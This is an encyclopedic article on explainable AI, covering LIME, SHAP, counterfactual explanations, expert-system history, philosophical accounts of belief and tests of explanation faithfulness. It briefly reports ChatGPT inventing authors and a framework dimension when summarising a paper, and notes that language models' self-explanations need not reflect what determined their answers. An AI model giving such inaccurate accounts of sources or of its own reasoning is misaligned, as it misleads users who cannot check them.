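# User-centred and system-centred explainable AI: do explanations of AI systems produce real belief?

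## How AI systems are explained and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system does what it does, such as refusing a loan, flagging a scan or recommending a film. The field exists because most modern AI systems are trained rather than written line by line. Engineers choose a general form of model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit past cases. Nobody decides what each parameter should mean, so engineers cannot simply look up the reason for a particular output.

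Some trained models are small enough to read. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) gives the example of a formula for the rent of an apartment: 2.1 times the area, plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms, plus 500. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see what an extra bedroom adds. Neural networks are much harder to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a network's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, and that it is extremely hard to convey this state to a layperson in a form they can reason with. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, write that the language models behind the popular chatbots have hundreds of billions of parameters and run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect. They add that the raw values would mean nothing to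 most people anyway. Size matters as much as type, since a formula with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, according to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

Lipton distinguishes two things that people might want from such a model. Transparency is a grasp of the mechanism itself. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about an output after the fact, and need not show how the mechanism works. People's accounts of their own conduct are post-hoc in this sense, since people may well decide by one process and explain by another. Post-hoc explanations appeal to developers because they can keep an accurate but opaque model and add the explanation later. However, the explanation is then separate from the system and can be wrong about it. Lipton warned early that tuning explanations to please their audience may, deliberately or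 not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year and started her job eight months ago asks a bank for a loan. The bank scores her application with a model trained on the repayment records of earlier customers, and refuses her because the score is low. The bank could explain the refusal to her in several quite different ways.

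Feature attribution gives each part of the input (each "feature", such as income or length of employment) a score for its contribution to the output. A well-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs each one through the bank's model and records the scores. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. Formally, LIME looks among simple models *g* for the one that minimises

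L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* imitates the bank's model *f* in the neighbourhood of this applicant, π fixes how quickly that neighbourhood fades out, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, in practice a cap on the number of features. The weights in the winning sum are the explanation: so much against her for income, so much against her for eight months in the job, something in her favour for a clean payment record. They hold only near her case. For an applicant with ten times the income the weights might look nothing like this.

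SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, explains the gap between a model's average output and its output for a particular loan applicant. It divides that gap among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose the model gives applicants a 70% chance of repaying on average and gives one applicant 40%. The estimate would be 55% based on her income alone and 65% based on her length of employment alone. Income therefore lowers the estimate by 15 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, an average of 20. Employment lowers it by 5 points if added first and 15 if added second, an average of 10. The two averages add up to the 30-point gap. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added.

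For images, the features are pixels or patches, and the result is a heatmap (or saliency map) that colours the regions that most influence the output. If the bank's system read scanned payslips, the heatmap might highlight the salary line. Many heatmaps are computed from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Lipton cautions that changing one pixel can produce a very different map.

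An explanation can also consist of cases. The bank could show the applicant the past customers whose files the model measures as most similar to hers, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. Or it could give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a hypothetical version of her application that would have succeeded. In an example from Wachter and her co-authors, an applicant earning £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed constant. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would produce *p′*.

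A counterfactual explanation assumes that everything else stays constant, but acting on it can change other features too. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe a model with two features, income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to raise her income may do so by changing jobs, which resets her length of employment, so the bank may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and she may qualify with a smaller increase than the explanation named. In both cases the counterfactual was true of the model but poor guidance about what to do.

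Rules state the conditions for a decision, such as refusing applicants who earn less than £35,000 and have been employed for less than a year. Some models consist of such rules. For others, an explanation method fits rules that approximate the model's decisions over some range of cases. A recipient can apply a rule to the next applicant more easily than she could apply a list of weights, but the rule doesn't explain why its conditions matter.

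Language models can explain their own output without a separate explanation method. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-explanation in its glossary. If the bank used a language model to vet applications, an employee could ask it why it turned this one down and get a paragraph about income, job tenure and the size of the loan. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people often read that text as an explanation. Models produce both kinds of text in the same way as any other, and nothing in that process guarantees an accurate record of what determined the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can at least influence it, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

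### Who receives the explanation

Recipients of explanations want different things. Developers want to find faults. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell postings about Christianity from postings about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure can't be trusted outside the test data and what to repair.

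An expert user, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has the narrower concern of whether to act on a particular output now. In another example from Ribeiro and his co-authors, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and about the patient, and much of the explanation's value to her depends on that knowledge.

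The person affected by a decision often has no such knowledge, and may not care about the model at all. Wachter and her co-authors give her three aims: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what she could change to get a different result. In practice, these aims call for different explanations. US credit law has long required lenders to give a refused applicant the "principal reasons", usually no more than four, in phrases such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Barocas and colleagues note that one officially suggested method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for other applicants. This identifies what counted most against her, whereas a counterfactual identifies the smallest change that would have got her approved, which may involve a quite different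 factor. Both could be accurate about the same refusal but give an applicant a different understanding of it. Lenders also choose which features to highlight, and Barocas and his co-authors worry that they will choose in their own interest.

Auditors (regulators, courts, a firm's own compliance staff) want to know whether the system treats people lawfully in general, for instance whether it discriminates. Wachter and her co-authors observe that legal scholars have therefore asked for the internal logic of decisions, while machine-learning researchers mostly wanted debugging aids for themselves. A European case concerned disclosure both to the person affected and to the authorities. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit rating by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union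 held that the person concerned must get a description of the procedure and principles actually applied. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, business secrecy does not, under the ruling, stop information from going to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. Ehsan and Riedl ask what a schoolboy who uses ChatGPT for his homework would gain from learning what makes neuron number 2142 activate, information that might be useful to an engineer.

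### From expert systems to chatbots

The earliest AI explanations came from expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules based on specialists' knowledge. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes its two explanation commands, WHY and HOW. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and if the infection had not come from the hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to a certain family of bacteria. Typing HOW showed where any of the established facts had come from.

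These explanations translated the very rules that the program had used, a fidelity that later methods struggle to match, but users were still dissatisfied. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a history written for a US defence research programme, reports that researchers had concluded by the mid-1980s that a summary of a program's inner workings, even if true, often failed to answer the user's question or was incomprehensible to her. For example, one MYCIN rule held that an infected patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The program could print the rule but could not explain why living there mattered, because it did not contain that knowledge. Doctors never adopted MYCIN, partly because of its poor explanations, but also because a consultation took twenty minutes and the wards had no terminals. Still, when a survey asked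 physicians to rank fifteen abilities of such a system, they put explaining its decisions first and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth.

One response was to model the user as well as the domain. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued that every explanation rests on assumptions about what its recipient already knows, and that a system with varied users needs to represent those assumptions explicitly. They proposed building a model of each user's beliefs by "eavesdropping" on the dialogue and tailoring the explanation to it. Interest in explanation then faded along with interest in expert systems, and Mueller and his co-authors call the roughly two decades from the early 1990s an "explainability winter".

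DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Research began in May 2017, and the programme closed in 2021. Its stated aim was to serve end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether a system's recommendation deserves further investigation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), wrote that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that explanations have to be judged by how well they help people. The programme planned experiments in which users did a task with full explanations, partial explanations or no explanations, or with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Researchers would then measure the users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system (their working idea of how it behaves), their performance and whether they trusted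 the system appropriately.

Mueller and his co-authors found that the new generation of explanation methods, like the first, were generally designed without regard for users' goals and knowledge. Ehsan and Riedl say that most deployed explanations serve AI engineers. In 2026, Afroogh and colleagues reported that the field still had no agreement on whom explanations are for, what they should achieve or how to measure their success.

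Language models have made it harder to put off settling the disagreement, because they supply explanations in fluent prose to anyone who asks, and fluency is a poor guide to truth. When Ehsan and Riedl had ChatGPT summarise one of their papers, it invented the authors' names and the publication details, and reported three dimensions in a framework that has two. The extra dimension, "cultural", was plausible enough that one of the paper's authors nearly missed the error. A reader can check a summary against the original document, but a refused applicant who reads a model's account of its own decision has no such document to check it against.

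*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, distinguishes measures of the explanation itself from measures of its effects on users. The bank could give its applicant a list of weights that matches the model to the second decimal place but leaves her with no idea, or a false one, of what would happen if she applied again. It could instead give her one rough sentence from which she correctly works out that another year in her job would be enough. The list is better by the first kind of measure because of its faithfulness (how accurately it describes what determined the output), while the sentence is better by the second. The dispute is over whether an explanation is good because of how it fits the system or because of what its recipient comes to believe.

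## What it means to believe an explanation

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that having only eight months in her job counted most against her. She may repeat this to a friend and then move to a better-paid job, hoping to improve her chances. Or she may stay because she realises that moving would reset her time in the job to zero. In both cases she would say she believed the explanation if asked, but she reasons with it only in the second.

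Research on explainable AI has no standard term for what the applicant has in the second case. This reference uses the term *real belief*, with its own definition that builds on older philosophy. A person really believes a claim if the belief guides her own inferences in new cases, outlasts the explanation that produced it, and responds to contrary evidence. The applicant really believes that short employment counted against her if she can use the point to advise a friend, can still do so a month after throwing the letter away, and would reconsider if she learned that a colleague with the same income and six months in the job got the loan. The definition does not require the claim to be true, and a false claim she really believes will mislead her more than one she merely repeats.

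### Newman, Peirce and Cohen

This report takes the word "real" from John Henry Newman, an English theologian. In *Notional and Real Assent* and *Real Assents*, two parts of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), he distinguished two ways of assenting to a proposition. A person gives notional assent when she accepts it as an abstraction, and real assent when she accepts it as a claim about things she can picture, using images that experience has left in her mind. One of Newman's examples is a public letter in which the Duke of Wellington gave a warning about the national defences. Everyone agreed with it, but it had no effect for eleven years. Then the anger of some French colonels, after an attempt on Louis Napoleon's life, made the danger vivid, and the public took up the volunteer movement with enthusiasm.

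Anyone who receives an explanation risks giving it only what Newman called profession, the weakest kind of notional assent. A philosopher's disciple may talk fluently about his master's doctrines and even know the arguments for them, but only as a careless schoolboy knows his Euclid. Newman described this as "professing to understand without understanding". A loan officer who can recite the weights in a feature attribution may understand them no better, so a recipient's ability to repeat an explanation is poor evidence that she believes it. Newman contrasted such disciples with pupils who did badly at theory but later turned out to have an "eye" for trade or engineering and could quickly see their way through new questions. The requirement that a real belief guide inferences in new cases is based on this ability.

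Newman would not have described real assent in terms of inference, which he thought was often clearest where assent was weakest. He thought the force of real assent lay in the imagination. But an experimenter cannot inspect a person's mental images, and vividness is a doubtful guide anyway, since, as Newman warned, a distinct image does not prove that its object exists. If a person has only ever seen a thing happen one way, that experience causes her strong assent but does not justify it. A bright patch on a scan could similarly strengthen a doctor's conviction without giving her any grounds for it.

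The American philosopher and scientist Charles Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), gave an account that is easier to test. He thought of belief as a habit that disposes a person to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises. The feeling of believing is a more or less sure sign of that habit. Habit also guides inference. Someone who sees a spinning copper disk stop between the poles of a magnet may expect other copper disks to do the same, out of a habit of treating one piece of copper like another. On this view, the applicant may hold her belief for months without it affecting her behaviour, until a job offer arrives and she has to decide. Habits also persist, so a real belief has to last after the explanation is over.

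The requirement that a real belief respond to contrary evidence comes from neither author. Peirce observed that people cling to their beliefs, and that a firm belief satisfies them whether or not it is true. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thought such stubbornness fails in practice, because people meet others who disagree and begin to doubt, but he did not make openness to evidence part of what belief is. Adding this requirement makes real belief narrower than belief in the ordinary sense. It is justified because people want explanations partly so that they can notice when a system goes wrong. If an explanation left a loan officer unshakeably sure that a model weighs employment sensibly, that belief would guide her inferences for years, and would be dangerous if the bank retrained the model.

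A person can meet these conditions to different degrees. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares belief to a personality trait such as a hot temper. Being hot-tempered means fitting a stereotype made up of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly. People can fit such a stereotype in some respects and not in others. The applicant might answer correctly when a researcher asks about the role of employment, then forget it when planning her career. Saying how far she fits the stereotype for believing the explanation is more informative than saying only whether she believes it.

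The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which is involuntary and comes in degrees. Acceptance is a policy of treating a claim as given in one's reasoning, which a person adopts voluntarily and either has or lacks. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. For example, a juror who has read damning press reports may feel sure that the defendant is guilty and still accept, for the purposes of the trial, that the prosecution has not proved it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is more than supposing or pretending. A loan officer working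 to a deadline may take a model's reasons as given while processing applications and doubt them after work.

Acceptance complicates the definition of real belief because it also guides inference. Cohen holds that a person who accepts some claims also accepts whatever she sees follows from them, but that people often fail to believe what follows from their beliefs. The loan officer may therefore reason more consistently from a claim she merely accepts than from one she believes, so good inferences at work don't show which attitude she has. Her inferences are better evidence when she no longer has a work reason to accept the claim, such as when a friend asks her one evening whether he should change jobs before applying for a loan.

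### The output, the reason and the system

"Believing an explanation" is also ambiguous about what the person believes. She may come to believe that the output is right, that the system produced it for the stated reason, or that the system is worth relying on. She can hold any of these beliefs without the others.

Suppose the branch manager has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close. He believes the refusal is right, since she would probably struggle to repay. But he has seen the model refuse people with similar incomes and twenty years in their jobs, so he doubts that employment was the reason, and he has a low opinion of the model. The applicant is sure that the stated reason is true and the model marked her down for having only eight months in her job, but she also thinks that she would have repaid the loan and that a bank should not use such a system. Many people who contest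 a decision are probably in her position. The head of lending has compared the model's scores with what thousands of borrowers later did, and she believes the model is worth relying on. But she knows that a clerk mistyped this applicant's income, so she thinks the refusal was a mistake, and she suspects that the reasons in the letters are boilerplate.

Each belief needs different evidence. The repayment records of similar borrowers help show whether the output is right. To check the reason, the bank could rerun the application with a longer period of employment. Deciding whether to rely on the system requires its record over many cases. An accurate explanation can strengthen one belief and undermine another. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes a classifier that reliably told pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, until LIME showed that it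 was using the snow in the background. A person who sees a picture of a wolf in the snow can then believe both the output and the reason, and stop relying on the classifier because she believes the reason. If a researcher asked her only whether she trusted the explanation, her answer would be hard to interpret.

### Understanding as an alternative goal

Some philosophers of AI think that explanations should aim at understanding, by which they mean more than felt understanding, the recipient's sense of having understood. Fleisher reports wide agreement among philosophers that understanding is more than an "aha!" feeling. He also quotes Babic and colleagues, who warn that explanations of opaque models leave people with a false impression of understanding.

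In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez distinguishes understanding something from merely knowing its cause. He gives the example of a man who has often heard in the news that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. The man knows why the planet is warming, but he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. To answer, he would need some understanding of the atmosphere as a whole. Páez concludes that understanding a single decision likewise requires some understanding of the model that made it.

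Páez's main argument for making understanding the goal is that understanding can tolerate some inaccuracy, whereas philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. He thinks explanations of opaque models cannot meet that requirement, because nobody can trace a particular decision back through the network to its causes. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, which helps passengers understand the system, provided that the map has the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez also argues that a focus on understanding makes developers consider who will receive the explanation, since a doctor or parole officer will never have a computer scientist's expertise. He treats trust as separate from understanding, since it involves a decision to accept an output and act on it. That decision depends on a person's interests and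 willingness to take risks, so two people with the same understanding may reasonably decide differently.

The claim about truth seems too sweeping. A bank can say that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, and can check this by running the model. Páez would deny that such a statement is an explanation. He also holds that people who change inputs and watch the outputs have only a weak basis for generalising, and that genuine "what if" reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. Anyone who settles for less, in his view, trusts the model like an oracle. His worry about how far such knowledge extends is reasonable, but it means only that no account of an opaque model's whole mechanism can be both true and simple enough for a recipient to follow. She can still have true beliefs about what the system would do. *Axe the X in XAI*, a later chapter by Páez, defines understanding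 through a person's success in using the system. An experiment could observe that more easily, and the standard seems easier to meet for a user who has learned by trial and error.

Fleisher defends simplified explanations against a specific objection. LIME's weighted sum works quite differently from the neural network it describes and sometimes gives different answers. Critics conclude that it offers rationalisations and no significant understanding. Fleisher grants the facts and denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

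*PV* = *nRT*,

relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. It treats the molecules as though they did not attract one another, although they do. A more accurate equation exists, but a student who learns the simple one still gains some understanding of gases. Biologists go further when they model vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and these falsehoods help to isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

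Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are useful in similar ways. A weighted sum is simple enough to follow. LIME gives some features no weight, which marks them as making no important difference, and it considers only small changes to the input, which keeps the focus on the patterns that matter to the recipient. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can exploit and manipulate its information about causal patterns (how changing one thing changes another). He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves room for other routes to understanding.

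The comparison with physics is weakest when we consider who receives the explanation. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, and none of them believes that molecules never attract one another. Fleisher himself says that this kind of idealisation works because a competent user recognises the falsehood at once. An applicant who reads a bar chart may not. A bar close to zero next to "other debts" means only that a small change in her debts would hardly have mattered, and Fleisher notes that a large change could still alter the output. If she takes the chart at face value and borrows £20,000 elsewhere before she reapplies, her real belief in the simplified account could harm her, though the same chart may give understanding to someone who knows its limits.

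Fleisher sets a limit of his own. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that their income was too low, it owes them a true reason, so income must have driven the decision. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP can pick out different features for the same output and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that nothing rules out successful uses in principle.

Real belief and understanding can therefore each occur without the other. Fleisher's account of understanding requires acceptance rather than belief, so a physicist can understand a gas through a law whose assumptions she does not believe. The applicant can really believe that short employment counted against her, and draw sound conclusions about changing jobs, without any idea how the model would treat someone with twice her income and half her time in work.

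### Justified belief in the system

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), discuss the belief that a system deserves reliance. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and use doctors working with medical AI as their example. An explanation fosters trust in their sense only if it justifies the doctor's belief that the system is trustworthy, helps cause that belief, and the belief leads her to monitor the system less. A naive enthusiast also stops checking, but because colleagues praised the system or its interface is pleasant. A careful doctor may believe the system is trustworthy and still check it. The doctor who meets their standard has used the system many times and learned its error patterns.

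Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can do this for doctors. Test results show how reliable a system is, and people can read them without an explanation. A doctor who uses an explanation to check an output is monitoring the system more, which on their definition means trusting it less. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion. He hesitates to overrule it because it is on average more accurate than doctors with his level of experience. Then he sees from a heatmap that the pixels that mattered most lie far from the lesion, and he follows his own judgement. The explanation has rightly weakened his belief in this output. It has also made the doctor and the system more reliable as a pair, so the patient may have more reason to trust them together. Ferrario and Loi conclude that for the public to trust AI, it must be able to trust at least some users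 not to trust AI fully.

The argument that explanations reduce trust depends on defining trust as the absence of checking, and Ferrario and Loi say that their a priori analysis cannot predict what doctors will do. Their point about test results does not depend on that definition, and it conflicts with Páez's view that a good record cannot establish trust by itself. He argues that future data may differ from past data, so people need to understand whether the model has learned the right patterns. The classifier that looked for snow had learned the wrong ones. Ferrario and Loi reply in effect that a model that has succeeded in many diverse cases deserves more confidence than an explainable one that developers have tried on a few. Either view can be right, depending on how well the tests cover the conditions the system will meet. An explanation adds little to the case for reliance when the coverage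 is good, but it may be the only warning before the system fails when the coverage is poor.

### Four hard cases

A clerk who must refuse every applicant below a certain score relies on the system completely, but this doesn't show what she believes. She may think the scores are excellent or absurd, or may accept them at work and give them no thought elsewhere. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who has read about a system's good test results and believes it is trustworthy, but is not free to check its outputs and wishes he could. His belief is not the reason he doesn't monitor the system. To find out what the clerk believes, one would have to see what she does when she has a choice, such as how she advises her brother about his application.

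The doctor who nods at a heatmap and then decides as she would have anyway may still have learned something from it, although she looks like one of Newman's notional believers. If the heatmap highlights a tumour she had already spotted, it gives her no reason to change her mind. She may also believe what it shows but have other grounds for the same treatment. Newman thought that even real assent affects conduct only indirectly, through hopes, fears and desires, which is a good reason to define real belief by its effect on inference. Following Peirce's phrase about the occasion arising, we can test her with a case in which the heatmap should make a difference, like the one where the highlighted pixels lay far from the lesion. If she nods at that heatmap too, she probably does not believe that it shows what drove the output.

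Someone can also reach a true belief from a false reason. Imagine a loan officer who reads that the model refused an applicant because she had not been in her job long, and concludes that she would not have repaid. He is right that she would not have repaid, but the model refused her because of her debts. Both his true belief about the output and his false belief about the reason may well be real beliefs that guide him, last and would yield to evidence. If the next applicant has no debts and has just started a well-paid job, he will wrongly expect the model to refuse her. Páez takes a similar example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. The man is right that his house burned down, but he may rebuild it with the same wiring. The definition counts such convictions as real beliefs because it describes how a person holds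 a belief. Anyone who wants explanations to produce knowledge must also require truth and good grounds.

Finally, an expert may believe on the system's track record alone. An underwriter who has watched the model succeed for ten years never reads its explanations. She really believes that it deserves reliance, and therefore usually that its outputs are right, but she has no belief about its reasons and doesn't pretend to have one. In *Notional and Real Assent*, Newman says that a person who accepts a proposition on authority, admitting that she does not understand it, is showing faith. He did not regard this as empty assertion, because her assent is to the authority. The underwriter's belief is also open to evidence, since a run of defaults would change her mind. But she can predict only that the model will probably be right again. She cannot say how it would score an altered application,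 and she may not foresee trouble with a new kind of borrower. Her case also shows that people can acquire real beliefs about a system without any explanation, so a researcher who finds such beliefs after an explanation cannot assume that the explanation produced them.

### What an experiment would have to measure

To test whether a recipient uses a belief in her own inferences, researchers would have to give her new cases whose answers she cannot copy from the explanation. They might tell her that short employment counted against one loan applicant, then ask her to predict the system's decision on another who has the same income but has just changed jobs. Her predictions would test her belief about the system's reasons. Researchers would need separate questions about whether she thinks the output was right and how far she would rely on the system elsewhere. They would also need a comparison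 group that sees the outputs without the explanation, since people may draw the right inference from common sense about loans. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers should ask at least some questions outside the recipient's role and reward accurate answers to them, so that she gains nothing by going along with the bank or the experimenter.

Durability has to be tested after the explanation is taken away. A recipient who answers well only with the chart in front of her is using it as a reference. That may be all she needs, but it does not show a lasting belief. The definition does not set a delay. A few months would be sensible for an applicant who plans to reapply next year. For a doctor who sees a new heatmap with every scan, the test may be whether she remembers a week later what kind of error the system tends to make.

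Responsiveness is harder to measure, because the researchers need evidence whose proper effect they know. They could show the recipient pairs of applications that differ only in length of employment and receive the same score, and see whether she becomes less sure that employment mattered. Some recipients should get irrelevant or very weak evidence instead, because someone who gives up her belief whatever the researchers show her is probably just being agreeable. Asking recipients for their confidence as a probability, before and after they see the evidence, would reveal partial shifts that a yes-or-no question would miss.

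## Judging an explanation by its fit to the system

Machine-learning researchers usually evaluate explanations without showing them to a recipient. The tests they can run this way are called system-centred criteria. The most prominent is faithfulness to what determined the output, and robustness, completeness and simplicity are also common. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness in 56% of the papers but had run a user study in only 11%.

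An explanation method is robust if it gives similar inputs similar explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define one measure of this, max-sensitivity, as

SENS(φ, *x*, *r*) = the largest value of ‖φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)‖ over all inputs *y* within distance *r* of *x*,

where φ(*x*) is the list of scores that the method gives for input *x*. Suppose one applicant learns that her income counted most against her, and another who earns £10 more but is otherwise identical learns that it was his debts. At least one of them has probably received a poor explanation. Sarpong and Commey also report that an attacker can produce almost any heatmap while barely changing the prediction. But a robust method can still be useless. A method that gave every applicant the same explanation would score perfectly, and if the bank's model has a sharp cut-off at £35,000, applicants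 on either side of it ought to get different explanations.

Broadly, an explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the decision. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, treat this as part of faithfulness, because an explanation that omits a decisive factor misrepresents the decision. For feature attributions, completeness usually means only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, such as an average applicant. The earlier SHAP example is complete because the 20 points for income and 10 for employment add up to the 30-point difference. A method that put all 30 points on the applicant's postcode would also be complete, even if the model did not use postcodes.

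Simplicity is the easiest property to measure. Researchers count the features in an explanation or measure how unevenly it distributes weight among them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is high when a few features hold nearly all the weight. People can take in only so much, so they are more likely to understand a short explanation, but its length is no evidence that it is true.

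### Two tests of faithfulness

The weighted sum that LIME fits near one applicant's case is a surrogate model, or stand-in, for the bank's model. A natural way to test it is to check whether the two models' outputs match. Suppose the bank's model gives the applicant a 40% chance of repaying, and the bank approves anyone at 60% or above. LIME's weighted sum adds 5 points for an extra £5,000 of income and 7 points for another year in the job. To test it, a researcher makes altered copies of the application, runs both models on each copy, and compares the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original application.

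| Altered application | Bank's model | Weighted sum | Gap | Weight for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 more income | 44 | 45 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One more year in the job | 46 | 47 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both changes | 62 | 52 | 10 | 0.4 |

The average squared gap, counting closer copies more heavily, is

(0.9 × 1² + 0.9 × 1² + 0.4 × 10²) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) = 19.

A cruder measure is the share of decisions on which the two models agree, here two out of three. The weighted sum gets the third wrong because the two changes reinforce each other in the bank's model, and a sum cannot represent that. A real test would use hundreds or thousands of copies, preferably ones that LIME did not use for fitting.

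The result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as close. If the third copy had a weight of 0.1, the average squared gap would fall from 19 to about 6, even though neither model had changed. A surrogate can also match the original model's outputs while relying on the wrong features. If the researcher tests it only on real customers, whose incomes and savings tend to rise together, a surrogate that relies on savings may match a model that uses income. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights, and concludes that a high fidelity score can mislead.

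The deletion test checks a feature attribution more directly. The researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's score after each removal. If the ranking is right, the score should fall sharply early on. "Removing" a feature from a loan application means replacing it with a neutral value, such as the average customer's. Suppose the model's score for refusal starts at 0.90. One attribution ranks employment first, then income, then debts, and the score falls to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.25. Another reverses the order, and the score falls to 0.85, 0.60 and 0.25. The average of the four scores is 0.50 for the first ranking and 0.65 for the second, so the first ranking does better. With images, researchers blur or black out pixels and measure the area under the resulting curve. They may also run the test in reverse, adding features to a blank input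 and looking for an early rise in the score.

For explanations that pick out a set of features *R*, such as the words in a film review that made it positive, the equivalent measures are

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone),

where *s* is the model's score for its original answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the answer should suffer without those words. Sufficiency, confusingly, should be low, because the words should support the answer by themselves.

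All of these tests feed the model damaged inputs. A photograph with a black square in the middle may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop regardless of what the square hides. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses this by removing the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and training a new model on the rest. It then checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after random removals. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. However, the new model may learn to rely on other features, so the result depends partly on the data. Redundant features are also a problem for ordinary deletion. If a file records income twice and the model uses both entries, deleting one may change nothing.

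### The Shapley axioms and a false inference

SHAP has a different kind of support. Its scores follow from axioms, which are properties that any fair division of credit should arguably have. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present, and let the output be 0 when none are. The Shapley axioms require that:

- the scores add up to the output with all features present (efficiency, which is the narrow kind of completeness);
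- two features that always make the same difference get the same score (symmetry);
- a feature that never makes a difference gets 0 (dummy);
- if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two (additivity).

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four. For *d* features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

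where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the difference that *i* makes when it joins *S*. The first is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the features arrive in random order.

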